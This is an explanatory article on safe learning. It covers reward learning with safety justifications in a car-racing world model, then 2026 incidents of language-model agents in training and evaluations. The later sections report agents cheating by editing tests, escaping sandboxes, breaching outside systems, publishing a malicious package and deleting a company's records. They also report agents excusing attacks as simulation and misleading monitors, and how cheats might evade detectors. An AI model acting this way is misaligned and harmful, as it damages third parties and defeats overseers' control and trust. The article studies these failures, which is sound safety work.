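Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues presented a successor called DROPJ in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* in 2026, and published a longer account in July. ReQueST uses a computer to search for informative clips, whereas in DROPJ a user produces them by driving inside the world model. The user presses the arrow keys, the model predicts the next image, and the user reacts to it as in a video game. The user can drive badly on purpose because nothing real is at stake.

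In the Car Racing game, ten imaginary drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. They took five minutes, compared with four hours of waiting for ReQueST's queries. The human drives were also more varied by Kazantzidis and colleagues' measure. To isolate the effect of using these drives, the researchers trained a car on them with ReQueST's own three labels. This car earned more reward than the ReQueST car, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06, ten test drives per method), and the car spent no less time on the grass.

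The drawback is that nobody looks for loopholes in the reward model. ReQueST's searches target the model's mistakes, which a person can't do when driving before the model exists. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a round or two of such searching afterwards, if there is enough computing time.

### What a reason adds to a preference

The computer cuts the imaginary drives into clips of 20 steps and shows them in random pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe. Only if both are does the user say which is better. The answers determine a label $\mu$:

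| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preferred clip | Label $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (not asked) | 1 |
| No | Yes | (not asked) | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 |
| No | No | (not asked) | 0.5 |

From the total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ that it predicts for the two clips, the reward model calculates the probability $p=e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$ that the user prefers the first. Kazantzidis and colleagues take this approach from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all pairs:

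$$-\left[\mu\log p+(1-\mu)\log(1-p)\right]$$

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when $p=\mu$. Suppose the first clip shows a car taking a bend neatly and the second shows one that has barely moved. Both are safe, so the label is 0.75, and the loss is smallest when $R_1$ exceeds $R_2$ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. If the second car drives onto the grass instead, the label is 1. No finite difference then minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. A difference of 3 points brings $p$ to 95 per cent, and 4.6 points brings it to 99.

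Safety also has more influence from the beginning, because the strength of the push is the distance between $p$ and $\mu$. When the model is undecided ($p = 0.5$), that distance is 0.25 for the neat bend and 0.5 for the grass. Without reasons, both preferences would get a label of 1, and the model would treat going slowly as no better than leaving the road.

From this, Kazantzidis and colleagues derive a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour. The proof shows that safety answers have a stronger effect on the reward model while it is uncertain. It doesn't limit how often the trained car will leave the road, because the planner adds up rewards over many steps, and enough progress could still outweigh a brief excursion. The labels also lose some information, because two clips that both end on the grass get the same label as two equally good ones. The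 model has to learn from other pairs that both were bad.

Before the world model was developed, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues had already used added reasons in *How to train your agent* to make an agent safer during learning without asking the user more questions.

### A slower car that stays on the road

One person took about 66 minutes to answer 500 questions with reasons, compared with about 59 minutes for plain preferences. In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it collected less reward than the best of those cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues would choose the plain version for a race and the one with reasons for a city centre.

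A second person then labelled the same kind of clips. The resulting car scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass in its test drives, while a model-free agent with access to the true rewards scored about 2,800. The two people's answers are evidence on whether humans can recognise danger, and in this game they agreed about it as long as they could see what was happening. When both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs with at least one unsafe clip, and on 22 of the 97 pairs in which both clips were safe. But both of them skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the world model had garbled the picture.

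The car trained with reasons also needed mostly correct answers about unsafe clips. It stayed safe when the experimenters falsified up to about 10 per cent of these answers, but not when they falsified more than 15 per cent. When they falsified 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car lost only a little reward and still kept off the grass.

A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars. The user names the most serious danger in a pair, and each danger has its own label in place of the 1. With potholes but no traffic, lowering the pothole label from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass label instead produced a car that swerved onto the grass to avoid potholes. With traffic, lowering the collision label also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. Giving safety reasons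 more weight than ordinary preferences no longer had a clear advantage in this version, since it led to fewer collisions with cars but more driving over grass and potholes.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested the car with new colours for the road and the grass. It coped when only one changed but did much worse when both did, probably because the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. The first snowfall on the mountain would change both. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) addresses this kind of mistake by tying each preference to the reason the person gives for it. The method predicted rewards up to 1.5 times as accurately as its competitors when conditions changed.

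### What "zero unsafe states" leaves out

The model-free agent in the racing game spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its score of 2,800. Kazantzidis and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which they describe as completely safe in training, with zero unsafe states.

The 50,000 figure counts steps on grass, not separate accidents. At 1,000 steps per drive, that equals 50 whole drives on grass. The agent also had little reason to avoid the grass. It lost 1 point for each step there and gained 10 for each new patch of road, so cutting a corner could raise its score, and it still cut corners after training.

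The zero is correct for the agent, which doesn't drive until training is over. But the experimenters had to drive to make the recordings for the world model. They played the real game 600 times for the simple version and 800 times for the one with potholes and traffic. They mostly drove safely but sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose, to stand in for past failures. They don't report how many. Rahtz and colleagues included the contractors' falls in their training total, and DROPJ's total wouldn't be zero if it were counted that way. The cliff-edge agent's total would also have been zero if Rahtz and colleagues had left out what humans did, as Kazantzidis and colleagues do.

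It is less clear how many recordings the method needs. With 25 instead of 600, the car in the simple game still drove surprisingly well, but with 10 it could hardly drive. Unlike Rahtz and colleagues, Kazantzidis and colleagues didn't test what happens without the unsafe recordings. They recommend including recordings of some failures, either from the past or from controlled conditions, such as a vehicle gently running into a foam barrier.

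Nobody can stage a fall from a cliff in this way, so a footnote in both 2026 papers redefines the unsafe states as the ones near the cliff, which a careful driver can visit and record. The contractors had done the same in the arena by giving −1 to states near the cliff. This approach works if people know in advance where the cliff is and how much distance a car needs to stop.

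## Training language-model agents that can act on real systems

An AI agent that works on computers can do harm wherever its commands reach, and nobody can identify every such place in advance and put it off limits. Developers still train these agents largely by trial and error.

### Learning by issuing commands

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools. When the model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each command is an action, one attempt at a task is an episode, and the state includes the text so far and the condition of every computer the model can reach.

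Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails a test. The model makes ten attempts and explores by choosing its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A grader, here a script that reruns the test, gives 1 point if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't. Two attempts repair the program, seven fail, and one cheats by editing the test so that anything passes. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the average score, which is 0.3. The seven failed attempts each get a weight of −0.3, which makes them less likely. The two repairs and the attempt that cheated each get +0.7, which makes them more likely.

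Suppose the test is broken, so that no repair can pass it. Out of 100 attempts, one edits the test. It gets +0.99 and each of the others gets −0.01. If training also divides by the standard deviation, as *SafeDojo* did for its robot arm, the cheating attempt gets almost +10, compared with about +1.5 for each success in the first example. The model can learn only to cheat from this task, and it learns that from a single attempt.

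Such tasks occur in practice. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), training environments where models can cheat, or must cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour in the company's Claude models. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to check them. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings, and returned them to use only after repairs. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms.

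### Why the sandbox has to be closed

The agent practises in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox serves the same purpose as a driving simulator, except that the agent's commands really run, on a machine that nobody needs. If the agent deletes every file, the developers discard the machine and start a fresh copy, which takes a few seconds.

Resetting a sandbox restores only what is inside it. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, the agent may send an email, alter a company's records or publish harmful software, and a reset will not undo any of these actions. The agent's exploratory mistakes then have real consequences, like those of a car on the mountain. The text on the agent's screen may look the same whether or not the sandbox is connected.

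Disconnecting everything from the internet would make training harder to run. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who explained that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gain would justify this for a company acting alone.

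### Pauses in training during 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the network. Developers can reset a policy, just as they can reset a machine, if they notice the bad behavior and have kept a copy from before it developed.

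The longer pauses came after agents had reached outside systems in evaluations over the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. The company also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which models above a certain capability use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

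This monitoring resembles the safety driver in Wayve's car, but it reacts more slowly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to stop the activity if they can't. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 360 in that hour.

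Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, with an automatic detector for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

Anthropic had modified this detector to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Suppose a task is so hard that honest attempts earn a point only once in a hundred tries, while cheating earns a point whenever the detector misses it. If the detector catches nine cheats in ten and gives them a score of 0, cheating still earns an average of 0.1, ten times as much as honest attempts. A penalty of −1 for getting caught lowers the average to −0.8. But cheats that go undetected still earn a point, so training also favours whatever made them hard to detect.

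On 20 September, an OpenAI model in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it reached a public chatbot service, and that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives this escape as the reason for the pause and says training resumed on 1 October. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with different events.

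### Breaches during evaluations

The best-known incident of the year happened outside training, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says the breach occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, in which several models ran with reduced safeguards and acted against the aims of their assigned tasks.

In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four took place in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude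 Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for similar cases. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is some evidence that training had caused no comparable harm. However, it relies on automatic searches, and an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident.

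### Exploration or a goal already learned

The July breach and Anthropic's four incidents happened during evaluations, which score a model without changing its policy. They therefore differed from the exploration through which the car learned about the cliff, although the agents did try things and react to the results within a single attempt.

Their actions look more like the pursuit of a goal they had learned earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the breach as an extended form of reward hacking. The agents had set up a message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there came from the hardest 22 per cent. Agents trying things at random would have had no reason to concentrate on the hardest ones.

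The September event is harder to classify. It happened during training, so the result could have affected the policy. But chance variation is a poor explanation for a purposeful series of commands. An agent that chose among 100 commands at random would produce a particular sequence of five about once in 10 billion attempts. A model that carries out such a sequence probably already had a strong tendency to do so. The event was an accident during online learning, but it probably wasn't exploration, unlike the car's first step over the edge.

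To test the connection between training and goals, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then put the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

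Because the starting model was the same, the comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model generally willing to do harm for a score. It is weaker evidence of how much this happens in ordinary training, where flawed environments are a small part of the mix. Anthropic's post also describes the results without giving rates.

Training a car to predict the fall is enough to keep it from driving off the cliff, because it gains nothing by doing so. A language model has usually been trained on text about stolen passwords and deleted databases before it first attempts a task, so it can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but it may still do the damage because that leads to a higher score. In that case, more knowledge about danger won't help much, and the developers have to change what earns the reward.

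### A copy of the web

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Its agents use what the company calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of web pages, along with browsers and coding tools. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". InfoCom adds that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks earlier.

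A stored copy of a shop's website, like a bus driver's log, lacks the results of actions nobody took. It can show the agent the shop's pages, but not the reply to an order that was never placed. If the order form has three menus with ten choices each, there are 1,000 possible orders, and the copy may not include the result of any of them. Engineers can fill this gap by building a simulated shop with a working stock list and checkout, where the agent can repeatedly buy the wrong item without charging anybody's card. But if the simulation leaves out customers, the agent can't learn from it that cancelling all open orders would upset them.

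The offline environment must also stay disconnected from the internet. OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

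In November, Anthropic also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That month, it also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay.

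### Language models that play the environment

Instead of programming every reply, developers can have a second language model invent them. It receives a description $d$ of the imaginary system, everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest command, and it writes what the tool would have returned:

$$o_t\sim p_\phi(\,\cdot\mid d,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's command at step $t$, $o_t$ is the invented reply, and $p_\phi$ is the second model. If the agent asks for a list of files, the second model makes up a plausible list. If the agent issues a command to delete the customer database, the second model might write a confirmation and, a few commands later, an error report from a shop that can no longer find its orders. None of the agent's commands run on a real computer. A grader then scores the whole exchange, and training proceeds as before.

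This is a world model in the same sense as in the car example, and the exchange is an imagined rollout. The model learned about danger mostly from text people wrote, including many accounts of failures and break-ins, so it can depict a disaster that never happened on the developer's own systems.

But the second model can contradict its earlier replies. It may, for example, list a file that the agent has already deleted, which an ordinary computer would not do. If each reply has a 99 per cent chance of fitting everything before it, a run of 200 commands has only a 13 per cent chance of staying consistent throughout. This matters because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Designers can have an ordinary program keep track of the files and use the language model only for the wording, but this brings back some of the engineering they wanted to avoid. As with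 any learned simulator, the agent may also exploit the second model's mistakes. It might find, for instance, that firmly announcing success leads the second model to invent a passing test.

Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments used this kind of simulation for its tests. A language model invented the result of every tool call, so the agent could attack a company that existed only in text. The experiment shows that such simulations can reveal a dangerous tendency without letting the agent harm anyone. It doesn't measure how well a skill learned from invented results works on real tools, because the training took place in ordinary environments.

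### Judging written scenarios

A simpler method leaves out the tools. The agent reads a description of a situation and writes what it would do, a judge scores the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, the agent can't finish its task but has found a colleague's password that would let it. The judge can be a person or a reward model trained on people's judgements. As in ReQueST, people who already know what is wrong can reject a harmful act without anyone having carried it out. A person can also judge a written scenario in seconds, and so cover far more situations than by reading transcripts of ten-hour runs.

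An agent trained on hypothetical situations may give the right answer but act differently when it carries out a task. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Longer exercises in which the agent has to act can test for this gap. Anthropic also found that adding more reinforcement learning environments designed to train good conduct reduced the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, which was one of the faults behind its incidents. It measured this on an evaluation not used in training.

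### When the agent thinks it is a test

Unlike a self-driving car, a language model can notice signs that it is in a simulation, such as an invented company name or a web page that never changes, and may treat the situation as an exercise. It might then behave better than usual because it expects somebody to be checking, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake.

The second problem appears in Anthropic's results from a simulated version of the evaluation in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so one could read their actions as harmless play-acting.

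Whether that reading is safe depends on how often a model would mistake a real system for a simulated one. If $q$ is the chance that it takes the situation to be simulated, the rate of harmful actions is

$$h=q\,h_{\text{sim}}+(1-q)\,h_{\text{real}}$$

where $h_{\text{sim}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are its rates when it takes the situation to be simulated and real. Suppose $h_{\text{sim}}$ is 50 per cent, $h_{\text{real}}$ is zero, and the model calls the test a simulation in 60 per cent of runs. That gives the observed 30 per cent. If it almost always recognises a real system, so that $q$ falls to 2 per cent, the rate in use is only 1 per cent. If it is just as ready to call the real internet a simulation, the rate in use is also 30 per cent.

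In the incidents, two of the models called the real internet a simulation. An internal research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but it continued the attack in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted from earlier points. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool outputs one at a time, without the earlier text, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

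Anthropic also edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements about being in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse. In July, Anthropic had accepted such statements as sincere, and it now says it shouldn't have. They can also mislead a monitor. A new one that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

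This limits what an agent can learn from hypothetical practice. If harmless exercises teach it that any action is acceptable in a simulation, it will be safe in use only if it recognises every real situation as real. If training penalises harmful acts in exercises that look artificial, the agent may learn to avoid those acts only in situations that look artificial. Making exercises more realistic helps with the second problem, but it also gives the agent practice in dismissing realistic details as part of a simulation.

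Under one of Anthropic's new rules, evaluators should tell the agent that it must not use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access, which may be false. The prohibition applies whether or not the surroundings are real, so it doesn't depend on the agent's guess. Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution, because agents that can't find one tend to look for one that isn't permitted. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests now include one.
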